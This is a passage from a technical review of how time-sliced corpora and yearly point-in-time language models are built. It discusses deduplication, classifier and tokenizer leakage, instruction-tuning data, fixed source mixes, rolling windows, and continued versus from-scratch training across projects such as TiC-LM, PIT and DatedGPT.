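because $s^8$ is the chance that one group agrees completely and $(1-s^8)^{14}$ is the chance that none of the 14 does. Two documents with 70% of their runs in common have a 56% chance of matching. At 80% the chance is 92%, and at 85% it is 98.8%.

MinHash deduplication is good at finding agency stories but bad for studying changed facts. If an editor replaces one word in a 400-word article, a minister's surname, the change affects five of the 396 five-word runs. The similarity $s$ is then 391/401, or about 0.975, and the chance that MinHash misses the pair is less than one in a billion. Deduplicating across years would therefore almost always delete one of the two versions, and with it the change that a time-sliced corpus is meant to record.

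### How TiC-LM prepared its monthly slices

Li and colleagues faced this problem at a much larger scale. They wanted each month's slice to be one a developer could have made at the time, so they did not let any operation on an older month depend on a later one.

The corpus starts from DCLM-Pool, the plain text that the earlier DataComp-LM project extracted from every Common Crawl dump up to December 2022. The researchers split this text by month and used the same scripts to extend it to July 2024. They applied filters from the RefinedWeb corpus, which use fixed rules and no training data, and kept only English text. This produced 114 slices from May 2013 to July 2024, each with 100 to 500 billion tokens, for 29 trillion in total. The experiments use a tenth of these tokens.

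Each slice's label is the month in which Common Crawl released the dump. Common Crawl can't release a page before downloading it, so this label keeps later text out as reliably as the crawl date would. There are more slices than the 96 crawls Hugging Face counts from 2013 to April 2024, perhaps because a crawl that ran past the end of a month produced two slices.

The standard DataComp-LM procedure removes near-duplicates across all dumps, but Li and colleagues removed them only within each month. They thought that removal across months could delete updated pages that differed from earlier versions only in a few important facts. It could also break their rule, because an old page might disappear from its own month when a similar page appeared years later.

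A compromise is to compare each new month with the earlier ones and remove repeats only from the new month, as researchers did for TiC-CLIP, a similar benchmark for models that link images and text. This keeps later months from affecting earlier ones but still loses the updated pages. Li and colleagues tried it in an appendix and left the choice to users of the benchmark. Their default keeps the repeats, so a page that stays online appears in slice after slice, and a model trained on all the slices in turn sees the same text many times.

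For yearly slices, a builder could use the rule that works for Wikipedia and keep only the last copy of each web address the crawler downloaded by the cutoff. This would remove repeats within a slice while keeping updates between slices.

### Quality filters

Fixed filtering rules, such as dropping pages that are mostly repeated lines, work the same way for pages from 2013 as for pages from 2023. Many corpora also use a classifier, a small model trained on examples to score each page for quality. Li and colleagues left out the last step of the DataComp-LM procedure because its classifier was trained on pages from every month.

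A quality filter built with a recent model can leak later information into a time slice through its choice of pages, even though every page existed at the time. This affects FineWeb-Edu, which both DatedGPT and SciTBERT use. Hugging Face had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, score a sample of pages out of five for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a classifier on the scores and kept pages with at least three points. A 2024 model therefore influenced which 2013 pages went into a 2013 slice, and pages about subjects that schools have since taken up may have been more likely to be kept.

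The effect is probably small. The scoring criteria are clear writing and relevance to school subjects, which change slowly, and most web text would fail them in any year. It matters more that the filter favours some topics over others. The share of business, finance and law text is 3.2 percentage points lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, which is a drawback for DatedGPT because Yan and colleagues test it on share prices.

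The only complete remedy is to leave out the classifier, as Li and colleagues did, but this means training on worse text. A builder could instead train a separate classifier for each cutoff on pages from before that date, but anyone labelling those pages today would know what happened afterwards. Kelly and colleagues avoided the educational filter by using plain FineWeb, and compensated for its lower quality by training on much more text.

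### Tokenizers

Tokenizers cause a subtler leak. GPT-2's tokenizer, like most, uses byte-pair encoding. Its makers started with single characters and repeatedly merged the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large corpus into a new token, until they had a vocabulary of about 50,000. Common words end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces, so the vocabulary reflects which words were common when the makers collected their corpus.

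Drinkall and colleagues used this 2019 tokenizer for all twelve models, including the one with a 2011 cutoff. Kelly and colleagues seem to have done the same for PIT, whose vocabulary of 50,304 entries looks like GPT-2's 50,257 rounded up to a multiple of 64, which is often done for speed.

A tokenizer trained on later text can hint to a model which terms later became common. Suppose a tokenizer from 2025 has a single token for "CRISPR", a gene-editing technique that became famous in the 2010s. A model with a 2013 cutoff would then read the word as a unit, while a tokenizer from 2013 might have split it into "CR", "ISP" and "R". The hint is slight, since the model can learn what the token means only from text up to 2013. Gebhart and Funk take it seriously because they use their models to measure how ideas develop, and a term that the model always reads whole may look more established than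 it was.

The effect is the opposite for a word coined after the early training text was written. Its token never occurs in that text, so the model has learned nothing useful about it and may handle the word worse than if it were split into familiar fragments. This makes the old model look more outdated than it is when tested on later text.

Gebhart and Funk avoid the leak by training a separate 50,368-entry tokenizer for each year on only the papers and patents available by its cutoff. Separate tokenizers make the models' representations incomparable and also complicate perplexity, which averages over tokens. If one model encodes a word as a single token with probability 1/16, and another encodes it as four tokens with probability 1/2 each, both give the word the same total probability, but their perplexities are 16 and 2. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would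 remove this difference.

For a yearly series, it takes less work to train one tokenizer on text from before the earliest cutoff and use it for every model. The tokenizer then can't contain information from after any model's cutoff, and the models' perplexities stay comparable. Newer words would split into more tokens, making the later models slightly less efficient.

Time Machine GPT's tokenizer dates from 2019, so it leaks later information only into the models with early cutoffs, not the 2020, 2021 and 2022 models. It can't have helped any model with "COVID-19", because that name did not exist in 2019.

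### Data for the second stage of training

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given and follows requests poorly, so developers usually train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. Almost all the available examples are recent, written by people or language models, so a model with a 2013 cutoff may learn about 2023 from them. Strictly, no model trained on such examples is a point-in-time model, because the examples did not exist at the cutoff. The builders of the yearly series settle for a weaker condition, that the examples contain no later information, and they try to meet it in three ways.

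Kelly and colleagues took public sets of examples and had another language model, gpt-5-nano, remove those with facts that could become outdated. About 89% of the 742,000 examples passed this filter and those for length and language. But a fact that will never become outdated can still be recent. Their instructions to gpt-5-nano give "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep, because it is history and won't change. React 18, a toolkit for building web pages, came out in 2022. The instructions also allow programming tasks that mention Amazon's Lambda service, which dates from 2014. The 2013 PIT model can therefore learn about both when Kelly and colleagues tune it, so the instruction-tuned versions of PIT do not have a strict cutoff. The leak is probably confined to software, but it would be unwise to use the early versions in a backtest on technology companies.

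He and colleagues set a stricter condition for ChronoGPT-Instruct. They asked GPT-4.1 whether each example referred to anything that appeared after 1999 or became important only after then. They told it to reject doubtful cases, and kept only the examples it passed with the highest possible confidence. About 425,000 examples remained, and the researchers used this same set for every model from 1999 to 2024.

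Because 1999 is the earliest cutoff in the series, the set is safe for all the models as long as GPT-4.1 judged correctly. He and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made mistakes. The set also teaches the 2024 model to answer as if it were 1999. In their trading test, the model from the year before the news had a smaller advantage over models from other years than in their earlier work without instruction tuning. They suspect that the shared examples made each model lose some of what it had learned from its own period.

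DatedInstruct, which Yan and colleagues made for DatedGPT, has separate examples for each year, taken from that year's training pages. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, scores pages for quality and sorts them into factual knowledge, analytical reasoning and creative writing. A separate search finds pages suited to teaching DatedGPT to follow a required format. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then turns each chosen page into questions and answers. It may use only words from the page and a fixed list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A simple program deletes the pairs that break this rule, which leaves about 60,000 for each year.

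The idea comes from research on summarising, which found that models write good summaries mostly by copying words from the source and adding connecting words. The rule has the advantage that a program can check it, whereas the other two filters depend on a language model's judgement. If a page from 2015 doesn't contain the word "coronavirus", neither do the questions and answers based on it.

The rule restricts only the words a pair can use, so Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the pairs contain no information beyond the source page is slightly too strong. A page from 2015 might list the candidates for the next American presidential election and add that the winner will take office in January 2017. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has trained on much later text, could write the question "Who will take office in January 2017?" and the answer "Trump" using only words from the page and the list. Such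 pairs are probably rare, since the model is supposed to draw on the page, but the checking program could not catch them. A builder could look for them by asking a second model whether the page supports each answer.

The strict rule does not seem to make the examples less useful for training. Yan and colleagues also tuned the 2024 versions of the two rival series on DatedInstruct and compared them with the builders' own tuned versions. With DatedInstruct, PIT's average over seven standard tests rose from 40.3 to 44.0 and ChronoGPT's from 35.6 to 36.8. PIT gained most in following checkable instructions, such as a limit on length, where its score rose from 19.2 to 30.1.

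Gebhart and Funk give SciTBERT a second stage of training, which teaches the model to place documents close together if they are near each other in the citation network. A network built from all citations to date would leak later information into earlier models. For example, two papers from 2012 that nobody connected until a review cited both in 2019 would already look related to a model with a 2012 cutoff. Gebhart and Funk therefore build a separate network for each year and include a citation only if both documents date from that year or earlier. They date patents by grant year in the network but by application year in the training text, so a patent can be in a model's training text for some years before it appears in the network. The network for 2025 links 28.1 million papers and 8.1 million patents through 642 million citations.

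## Holding the mix of sources fixed with a rolling window

For the slices to differ only in date, the builder has to fix how many tokens each source contributes to every slice and how far back those tokens may go. If each slice instead contained everything available by its cutoff, the mix of sources would also change, because the supply of news, encyclopaedia articles and other web pages varies from year to year.

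### How the mix drifts

The web corpora in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* are FineWeb-Edu, Nvidia's Nemotron-CC and DCLM-Baseline, the filtered corpus of the DataComp-LM project. Besides measuring document length and compressibility, the researchers ran a topic classifier on each year's pages and compared the topic shares with those of 2013. The shares moved further from their 2013 values almost every year in all three corpora, as did the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

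They also used an embedding model, which turns documents with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and averaged these lists for each year. Within a single corpus, the average eventually moved about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half as far as the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Changing the year can therefore shift the average as much as changing the corpus.

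The filters don't seem to be the cause. Average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed over the years, and the quality mix of Nemotron-CC shifted noticeably only in its last two years. Machine-written text can't be the main cause either, because the other trends began long before it rose after November 2022. A count of four phrases typical of machine-written text, including "delve" and "rich tapestry", confirms that timing.

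The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more websites. Li and colleagues measured what share of their monthly slices came from Wikipedia and from a list of news sites, and both shares dropped steeply that year, probably because thousands of new sites diluted the old ones. News and encyclopaedia articles would therefore make up a smaller share of the training data for a model trained on raw web text from 2018 than for one from 2016, and the later model might do worse on both for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. Li and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own results. Some of their models that were trained again on older months did slightly better on current Wikipedia and news pages, although they did worse on current web pages as a whole.

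The drift is much larger when a corpus combines sources that grow at different speeds. The table compares the text available to Gebhart and Funk for SciTBERT, by their own token estimates, with the shares they used for training.

| Source | Share of all text available by 2013 | Share of all text available by 2025 | Share in every training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text of scientific papers | 24% | 4% | 47.1% |
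| Abstracts of scientific papers | 2% | 0.5% | 11.8% |
| US patent applications | 23% | 1% | 35.3% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 52% | 94% | 5.9% |

If Gebhart and Funk had trained on everything available, nearly half of the 2013 model's text would have been scientific and technical, and almost all of the 2025 model's text would have been web pages. They avoided this by sampling each source at a fixed rate. The choice of rates is still a judgement, but the same rates apply to every year.

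### The token budget and the 60:40 ratio

Drinkall and colleagues fixed the mix for a similar reason. They point to specialised models such as BloombergGPT, which was trained on a large amount of financial text, as evidence that the kinds of text in a corpus affect what a model does well. By their token counts, without a fixed ratio, the last five years of news would have risen from 22% of the available text in 2011 to 34% in 2022, with the rest coming from Wikipedia.

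Each model is trained on 2.5 billion tokens (about 20 per parameter), of which 1.5 billion (60%) come from news and 1.0 billion from Wikipedia.

The ratio and the budget together determine how large a model the series can support. If $A_s(y)$ is the amount of text from source $s$ that slice $y$ may draw on, and $f_s$ is that source's share of the mix, then the largest budget that every slice can meet without repeating text is

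$$B_{\max} = \min_{s,\,y} \frac{A_s(y)}{f_s}$$

For Time Machine GPT, news in 2011 sets the minimum. The archive held 1.77 billion tokens by then, and dividing by 0.6 gives a budget of 2.95 billion tokens, enough for a model of about 148 million parameters. Wikipedia in the same year would have supported a budget of 15.4 billion tokens. The GPT-2 small design was therefore close to the largest that a series starting in 2011 could use. Starting in 2015 would have allowed models of about 260 million parameters but made the series four years shorter.

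The ratio also determines the first year of the series, which is 2011 at 60% news. An even split needs only 1.25 billion tokens of news, slightly less than the archive held at the end of 2010, so the series could have started that year. With 40% news, it could have started in 2009.

Given these consequences, there is surprisingly little evidence for the ratio itself. Drinkall and colleagues trained test models on seven splits, from 20% to 80% news, for both the 2011 and 2020 data, and compared the models' average scores on four standard tests. In 2011 the averages ranged from 47.85 to 48.08, with 60% and 70% news tied for first. In 2020 they ranged from 47.81 to 48.20, with 40% news first and 60% second. The researchers chose 60% because it did well in both years.

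Differences of less than 0.4 points provide almost no information. One of the four tests gave exactly the same score for all fourteen models. Another, PIQA, has 1,838 questions with two possible answers each, so chance alone would move a guessing model's score by more than a point. The models score close to chance on some of these tests. Drinkall and colleagues say the tuning was not rigorous because training every possible configuration would have cost too much.

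The described mix was also impossible for one of the seven splits. With 80% news, the 2011 model would have needed 2.0 billion tokens of news, more than the archive held at the time. Either the news share was lower than stated or some articles were included more than once.

None of this makes 60:40 a bad choice, because comparisons between years depend far more on keeping the ratio fixed than on finding the best one. But the tests don't show that 60% news is better than 40%, and a builder could choose a ratio for other reasons, such as starting from an earlier year or training a larger model.

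Drinkall and colleagues tested the token budget in the same way, training 2020 models on 2.5, 5 and 10 billion tokens. The averages were 48.2, 48.2 and 46.4, and they concluded that more data does not help. News was again in short supply for the largest run. At 40% news, it needed 4.0 billion news tokens, but the five years up to 2020 held 3.9 billion.

### Weighting recent news

Within the five-year window, Drinkall and colleagues favour recent articles. Each article $i$ gets a weight that depends on its age in days, $D_i$, and the weight determines its probability of selection, $P_i$:

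$$W_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{\max}-D_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad P_i = \frac{1/W_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} 1/W_j}$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of the window in days, about 1,826, and $N$ is the number of articles in it. The paper does not define $D_{\max}$, but it is presumably the greatest age in the window, which equals $\tau$. Older articles have larger weights, and the probability of including an article is inversely proportional to its weight, so older ones are less likely to be included.

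An article published on the cutoff date has an age of 0 and a weight of $e^{-1}$, while one from the first day of the window has a weight of 1. The chance of drawing an article is inversely proportional to its weight, so the newest article is $e$, or about 2.72, times as likely to be drawn as the oldest. An article in the middle of the window is about 1.65 times as likely as the oldest. The chance halves with about every three and a half years of age.

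The weighting mildly favors recent news. If the archive held the same amount of news for each of the five years, the newest year would supply 29% of the draws and the earlier years 23%, 19%, 16% and 13%. Without weighting, each year would supply 20%.

The formula uses each article's age in days, which the yearly files of the WMT archive do not give. Drinkall and colleagues describe the archive as a text stream, so they may have used an article's position in the stream in place of a date. In that case, any preference within a year is random unless the files happen to be in date order. The weighting can still favor newer years over older ones. If every article is treated as published in the middle of its year, articles from the newest year are 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as those from the oldest.

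A more serious problem is that the weighting has little effect when the sampler has to take nearly all the text there is. The table shows how much of the available news each slice used. The last column is a rough calculation from the yearly token counts. It assumes that every article was published in the middle of its year and that no article is used twice.

| Cutoff | News in the five-year window (billion tokens) | Share of it used | Estimated share of the slice's news that dates from the cutoff year |
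|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.27 | too little | – |
| 2011 | 1.77 | 85% | 31% |
| 2012 | 2.08 | 72% | 24% |
| 2013 | 2.40 | 63% | 36% |
| 2015 | 3.11 | 48% | 29% |
| 2018 | 3.50 | 43% | 21% |
| 2020 | 3.90 | 39% | 35% |
| 2022 | 4.49 | 33% | 31% |

By the same calculation, an article from 2011 had a 93% chance of entering the 2011 slice and an article from 2007 had a 70% chance, a ratio of 1.3. In the 2022 slice, the chances were 43% for articles from 2022 and 22% for articles from 2018, a ratio of 1.9. The same formula favored recent articles much less in the 2011 slice than in the 2022 slice.

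The last column doesn't rise or fall steadily because it depends more on the uneven size of the archive than on the weighting. The archive holds little news from 2018 and a lot from 2017, so the 2018 model got about a fifth of its news from its own year, while the 2013 model got more than a third. Although the mix of sources is constant across the series, the age of the news varies. If the 2018 model seems less up to date than its neighbours, the age of its news is one possible reason.

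A builder could remove this difference by setting a quota for each year of the window, such as the 29%, 23%, 19%, 16% and 13% that the formula gives for years of equal size. With 1.5 billion tokens of news per slice, the WMT archive has enough text to meet these quotas for every cutoff from 2014 on. The 2013 slice would fall short by only about 3 million tokens, because the 2010 file is small. The 2011 and 2012 slices would have to contain less news. Losing the first two or three years seems reasonable if it gives the remaining slices the same age profile, at least in a study that compares them closely.

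### Changes inside each source

A fixed ratio controls how much Wikipedia text a model gets but not which articles. Drinkall and colleagues drew the articles outside the core at random. An ordinary article's chance of selection fell from about 15% in 2011 to about 9% in 2021, because the encyclopaedia grew while the Wikipedia share stayed at 1.0 billion tokens.

If the draws were independent, an ordinary article that existed in all twelve years would appear in 1.3 of the twelve training sets on average, and about a quarter of such articles would appear in none. An experimenter could easily mistake an article's absence from one year's training set for forgetting by the model.

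To keep mostly the same articles in neighbouring slices, the builder gives each page ID a random value once, ranks the pages by that value, and fills every year's Wikipedia share from the top of the same ranking. New pages enter the ranking at their own random positions. Each article appears as it stood at the end of the slice's year, so the remaining differences between neighbouring slices are mainly edits. The ranking uses no information about what later became important, so it does not leak future information into earlier slices.

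The news text can also change while its share of the mix stays fixed. The WMT organisers collected articles from websites, and if they added or lost a large newspaper, the style and subjects of the news would shift. Drinkall and colleagues do not report the outlets by year.

The problem is greatest for series that use a single web corpus. DatedGPT uses only FineWeb-Edu and PIT uses only FineWeb, so neither has a ratio of sources to fix, and the drift in topics carries over into the models. A builder could sort the pages by topic and take the same share of each topic every year, but the classifier could leak later information through its choices, as a quality filter can. Keeping only websites that appear in the crawl every year would remove the jump of 2017, but it would also favour sites that survived, and a cutoff should prevent that kind of selection by later events. Sorting by broad topics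 seems safer, since the boundary between, say, sport and medicine has hardly moved since 2013.

### A window, everything so far, or a single year

Builders follow three policies on how far back a slice may go. Time Machine GPT uses a rolling window. Most of the other series, including SciTBERT, PIT and ChronoGPT, are cumulative, with each slice containing text from every year up to the cutoff. StoriesLM is also cumulative, and Kocur describes it as a family of 125 encoder models trained on an expanding sequence of historical text. The third policy is to use text from one year only. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* does this in its main experiment, training a separate model of 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens from each year of each corpus.

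Cumulative slices make full use of scarce text and give each model training data from the longest possible period. But the average age of that data rises with each slice, because the newest year makes up a shrinking share of the total. The next table shows this for FineWeb-Edu, using Gebhart and Funk's token counts. "Newest" refers to the crawl date.

| Cutoff | Newest year's share of a cumulative slice | Newest year's share of a five-year window |
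|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35% | 35% |
| 2019 | 19% | 22% |
| 2021 | 14% | 19% |
| 2023 | 9% | 18% |
| 2025 | 7% | 17% |

Text from 2014 made up 80% of all FineWeb-Edu text through that year. A random sample of the cumulative slice would therefore be mostly 2014 text for the 2014 model, but a mixture of thirteen years for the 2025 model. This change in mix would cause part of any difference between early and late models. A rolling window keeps the mix steadier, although it also depends on how much Common Crawl collected each year.

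Kelly and colleagues avoid the random mixture by training PIT on the text in date order, so the newest pages always come last and probably influence the model most. They do not control what kinds of pages the newest ones are.

A rolling window complicates tests on text older than the window. The 2022 Time Machine GPT model trained on no news from before 2018, so it can know about the events of 2012 only from Wikipedia or from later articles that look back. If it does badly on news from 2012, it may be because it never trained on any. That can't explain why a cumulative model does badly on the same text, because it did train on news from that year.

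Single-year slices give the sharpest contrast between models, but they need a lot of text from each year. No single year of the WMT archive has the 1.5 billion tokens of news that Time Machine GPT needs. The smallest year from 2011 on is 2012, with 427 million tokens. If news makes up 60% of the training data, that is enough for a model of only about 36 million parameters, a quarter of what the rolling window allows. A single year of web text is enough, at least for small models.

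It isn't clear whether each DatedGPT model was trained on a single year of text or on everything up to its cutoff. Yan and colleagues mention about 100 billion tokens per year, which suggests single years, but also data available up to each cutoff, which suggests cumulative slices. Most years have enough text either way. But Gebhart and Funk count only 23 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu for 2013, the first year. Unless the two groups count tokens very differently, the 2013 model must have been trained on the same pages about four times under either policy, while the 2024 model could be trained without repeating any.

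SciTBERT shows the effect of a fixed mix on a cumulative corpus more openly, because Gebhart and Funk publish how many times each model trained on each source. To keep abstracts at 11.8% of the training text, the 2013 model trained on all the available abstracts 3.4 times, while the 2025 model trained on only two-thirds of them, once each. They also increased the token budget from 23.5 billion in 2013 to 52.6 billion in 2025, so that each model uses up its scarcest main source. That source was the full text of papers until 2014 and patents from 2015 on.

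The later SciTBERT models got more than twice as much training as the first, on more varied text. Gebhart and Funk wanted the best model for each cutoff, so the growing budget makes sense. For measuring change over time, it would have been better to train every model on the 2013 budget, even though the later models would have been weaker.

### Testing a window against cumulative text

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* compared two of these policies. At each cutoff, one model was trained on all FineWeb text so far and another on only the last five years. This was repeated with five training recipes, which differed in learning rate and weight decay (two settings that control how the parameters change at each step). The models' perplexity was then measured on the following year's text from FineWeb, PubMed (biomedical papers) and arXiv (papers mostly in physics, mathematics and computer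 science).

The five-year model usually had lower perplexity on the next year's web text and on PubMed, but neither policy had a clear advantage on arXiv. A plausible explanation is that mathematical writing goes out of date slowly, so an old page is nearly as useful as a new one, while web and medical text change faster.

A smaller experiment in the same work supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the finished models a little more on 1.6 million tokens of papers from a single year, repeating this for each year of the window. Training on the most recent year always gave the best results on the following year's papers for PubMed, but did so in only 12 of 18 cases for arXiv.

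They also asked how a developer could tell in advance which policy would do better. Testing both models on the latest year of the target text correctly predicted which would do better the next year in 97% of cases. With test data five years old, the method was right only 51% of the time on web text, about the same as chance, but it stayed reliable for PubMed and arXiv.

These results support a window, but only weakly for a time-sliced corpus. The test measures which model best predicts next year's text, whereas a series of yearly models is meant to make the years comparable. The researchers also suggest keeping some text from every period and sampling it less often as it ages. Drinkall and colleagues' weighting does this within its five-year window but drops all older text.

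Li and colleagues tried a weighting without a rolling window's cutoff while updating a model month by month. Half the tokens came from the current month and a quarter from the ten months before it. Each earlier group of ten months got half as much as the group after it, and the oldest group got the remainder. They compared this with simpler rules that gave the current month a fixed share and divided the rest equally among all earlier months.

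The best share of tokens to take from the current month depended on the subject. Li and colleagues tested the models on the documentation of two software libraries and measured how far each model's loss was above that of a model trained on all months up to July 2024. For PyTorch, which came out in 2016, the gap was 0.083 when the current month supplied 90% of the tokens and 0.171 when it supplied 10%. For NumPy, which dates from 1995, the 10% share did better, with a gap of 0.045 compared with 0.072 for the 90% share. The decaying weights gave gaps of 0.087 for PyTorch and 0.068 for NumPy, both rather close to the 90% results. Across all their tests, a fixed share of about 70% usually did better than the decaying weights, and they recommend half or slightly more as a compromise.

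A builder should use one window and weighting rule for all the slices, even a mediocre one, instead of looking for the best rule at each cutoff, because a single rule keeps the slices comparable. A series with a three-year window in 2015 and an eight-year window in 2020 might predict better every year, but its models would again differ in something other than the date. The builder can check how much the rule matters by retraining the models for a few slices with a different window and seeing whether the differences between years remain.

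## Training the yearly models from scratch or by continuing from the year before

A builder can train each year's model from scratch, starting from random parameters and using only that year's slice. An alternative that takes less compute is to train a single model on the text in date order and save a copy, called a *checkpoint*, after each year's text. The 2016 model is then the 2015 model trained further on the 2016 slice.

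Unlike temporal adaptation, both methods respect the cutoff, because no model trains on text from after its own year.

### Separate runs

Drinkall and colleagues trained every model from scratch, as did Yan and colleagues. Each DatedGPT model was trained for 25,000 steps, each on 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for a total of 105 billion tokens. When the models have the same design and amount of training, chance is the main explanation, other than the training data, for any gap between years.

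Loss seems to vary little between repeated runs. Li and colleagues ran one of their TiC-LM configurations three times, and the standard deviation of the loss was under 0.001 on web text and at most 0.004 on software documentation. The average score on 22 standard tests varied by 0.3 points. Those models had 3 billion parameters, and much smaller ones may vary more.

Separate runs also let a builder with enough computers train all the models at once. If someone finds a misdated file in the 2015 slice, the builder retrains only the models that used it, whereas a continued run has to be redone from 2015 onward. A strict rolling window requires separate runs, because a continued model keeps some trace of every year it has trained on. Separate tokenizers like SciTBERT's require them too, because the same token number would stand for different text in different years.

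The drawback is the computing time, which Yan and colleagues put at about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours for each "round of pretraining". They must mean one model, because training all twelve in that time would require the chips to run at more than four times their top speed. The whole series therefore took about 24,000 GPU-hours.

### One run in date order

Kelly and colleagues report that PIT-4B, the larger of the two PIT models, took about 28,000 GPU-hours on newer and faster chips. The two projects trained on similar amounts of text in total. Yan and colleagues divided 1.2 trillion tokens among the twelve DatedGPT models, which have 1.3 billion parameters each, while Kelly and colleagues used 1 trillion tokens to train PIT-4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters.

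The 2024 PIT model scores 72.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, compared with 53.2% for the 2024 DatedGPT model and 25% for guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the two models score nearly the same, 35.1% for PIT and 34.7% for DatedGPT, perhaps because DatedGPT trained on educational pages.

Giving each year's model as much training as the final PIT-4B checkpoint would have taken twelve runs of a trillion tokens, or about 336,000 GPU-hours. A fairer comparison gives each separate model only as many tokens as the matching checkpoint had. If $Y$ is the number of yearly models and the text is spread evenly over the years, separate training costs

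$$\frac{1}{Y}+\frac{2}{Y}+\dots+\frac{Y}{Y}=\frac{Y+1}{2}$$

times as much as the single run. For twelve years that is 6.5 times as much.

Saving extra checkpoints during a continued run takes almost nothing beyond disk space. The National Bureau of Economic Research's edition of the PIT paper, also by Kelly and colleagues, describes monthly rather than yearly checkpoints. Most laboratories could not train monthly models from scratch.

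Continuing from the year before saves compute but makes the checkpoints harder to compare, because later checkpoints have also trained on more text. No analysis of the checkpoints alone can separate the effect of the date from the effect of the amount of training. If PIT-4B's text were spread evenly across the years, the 2013 checkpoint would have trained on about 83 billion tokens and the 2024 checkpoint on twelve times as many.

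According to its model card, ChronoGPT was also updated year by year, which makes the effect of newer text easy to confuse with the effect of more text. He and colleagues compared the answers of its instruction-tuned versions with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a modern model of similar size. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answer 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8% of the time. He and colleagues take this as evidence that more recent text improves instruction following. But by the model card's figures, the 2024 model had also trained on four times as much text as the 1999 model, which would probably have helped regardless of the text's date.

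The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, also differs between PIT's years. Kelly and colleagues held it at its peak for the first half of the run and then lowered it steadily to the end. Language models usually improve as the learning rate falls, because their parameters settle. The early PIT checkpoints were saved while the rate was at its peak and the last one when it was at its lowest, so the later models have an advantage unrelated to their dates.

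The falling learning rate may also make the model learn less from the newest text. If the text is spread evenly across the years and the rate falls to about zero, the model trains on the 2024 pages at a twelfth of the peak rate on average. The 2024 checkpoint may be less accurate on facts from 2024 than the 2018 checkpoint is on facts from 2018, even though it is the better model overall.

A builder can avoid both effects by raising and lowering the learning rate once per slice, so that every checkpoint comes at the end of a cycle. This also makes it easy to add 2025 when its text becomes available, whereas a single long decay fixes the end of the run in advance.

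### Two descriptions of the same models

Su and colleagues, who reuse these models, describe them as separate runs rather than a continued series. They write that the PIT-4B models were trained "on yearly partitions of FineWeb" and that the eight models for 2017 to 2024 differ in the crawl year of their data.

The PIT models are almost certainly checkpoints of one run. Kelly and colleagues describe one "temporally ordered stream of tokens" and compare their method to continual learning, the study of models that keep training as new data arrives. The model page for the December 2018 checkpoint, Diamegs' *PIT-4B*, mentions "chronologically-ordered monthly snapshots". The compute used also fits a single run, since 28,000 GPU-hours at the reported speed is enough to process a trillion tokens once.

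Whether the yearly models are trained from scratch or continued from the year before affects what Su and colleagues can conclude. They wanted to identify test questions that depend on knowledge that is more common on the web in some years than in others. For each question, they measured the loss of all eight models on the question and its correct answer, then divided the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean. They took a high score as a sign that the question depends on such knowledge.

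Suppose the 2017 checkpoint has a loss of 2.7 on one question and the loss falls by 0.1 with each yearly checkpoint, reaching 2.0 in 2024. The mean is 2.35 and the standard deviation is 0.23, so the score, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.10. On another question, the loss alternates between 2.2 and 2.5 because the subject keeps going in and out of the news. The mean is the same, but the score is only 0.06. The first question counts as more variable, although its subject may have been equally common every year and the model may just have improved with training.

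This could also explain part of Su and colleagues' main result. In six other models, accuracy rose faster late in training on high-scoring questions than on low-scoring ones, and ended an average of 7.3 points higher (adjusted for guessing). If a high score partly identifies questions that PIT-4B was still learning late in its run, we would expect other models to learn them late too. Su and colleagues controlled for average loss, which reduced the gap to 3.7 points, but not for steady improvement from one checkpoint to the next. They could test this explanation by removing each question's trend before computing the score, or by repeating the calculation with DatedGPT, whose models all had the same amount of training.

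### Continued training against retraining

Li and colleagues designed TiC-LM to find out how good a continued model can be. They ran more than 150 experiments with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, using the 114 monthly web slices described earlier. Each run began with 110 billion tokens from the first slice, May 2013, because they reasoned that a developer would have plenty of text for a first model and would not want to wait years for a usable one. The remaining tokens were divided equally among the other 113 months, so a run of 440 billion tokens used 2.9 billion a month after the first, and a run of 220 billion used just under 1 billion.

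For comparison, they retrained a model from scratch about every two years, seven times in all, on a mixture of data from every month available by then. Each model was trained on as many tokens as the 220-billion-token continued run had used by the same date. The seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total. To test a date between two retrainings, they used the latest retrained model available, as would happen in practice.

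The table gives the main results for the 3-billion-parameter models. Each figure is a model's loss on held-out web pages minus the loss of the last retrained model, which had trained on text from every month up to July 2024. A positive figure means the model did worse than this reference, and a difference of 0.08 means its perplexity was about 8% higher. Excess loss instead uses a reference model trained only on the test year.

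| Training | Total tokens | Pages older than the model | Pages from the model's own month | Pages newer than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, new text only | 440B | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Continued, new text only, decaying learning rate | 440B | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Continued, half old text | 440B | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Continued, half old text, decaying learning rate | 440B | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
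| Continued, equal shares of every month | 440B | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retrained about every two years | 1.16T | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

In all the continued runs shown, the learning rate rises and falls once a month. "Decaying" means the monthly peak also gets lower over the years. Even without this decay, the best monthly peak was a thirtieth of the rate used for the first slice.

The combination in the fourth row is the most useful. It nearly matches the retrained series on older pages, does better on the other two kinds, and uses 2.6 times less computation.

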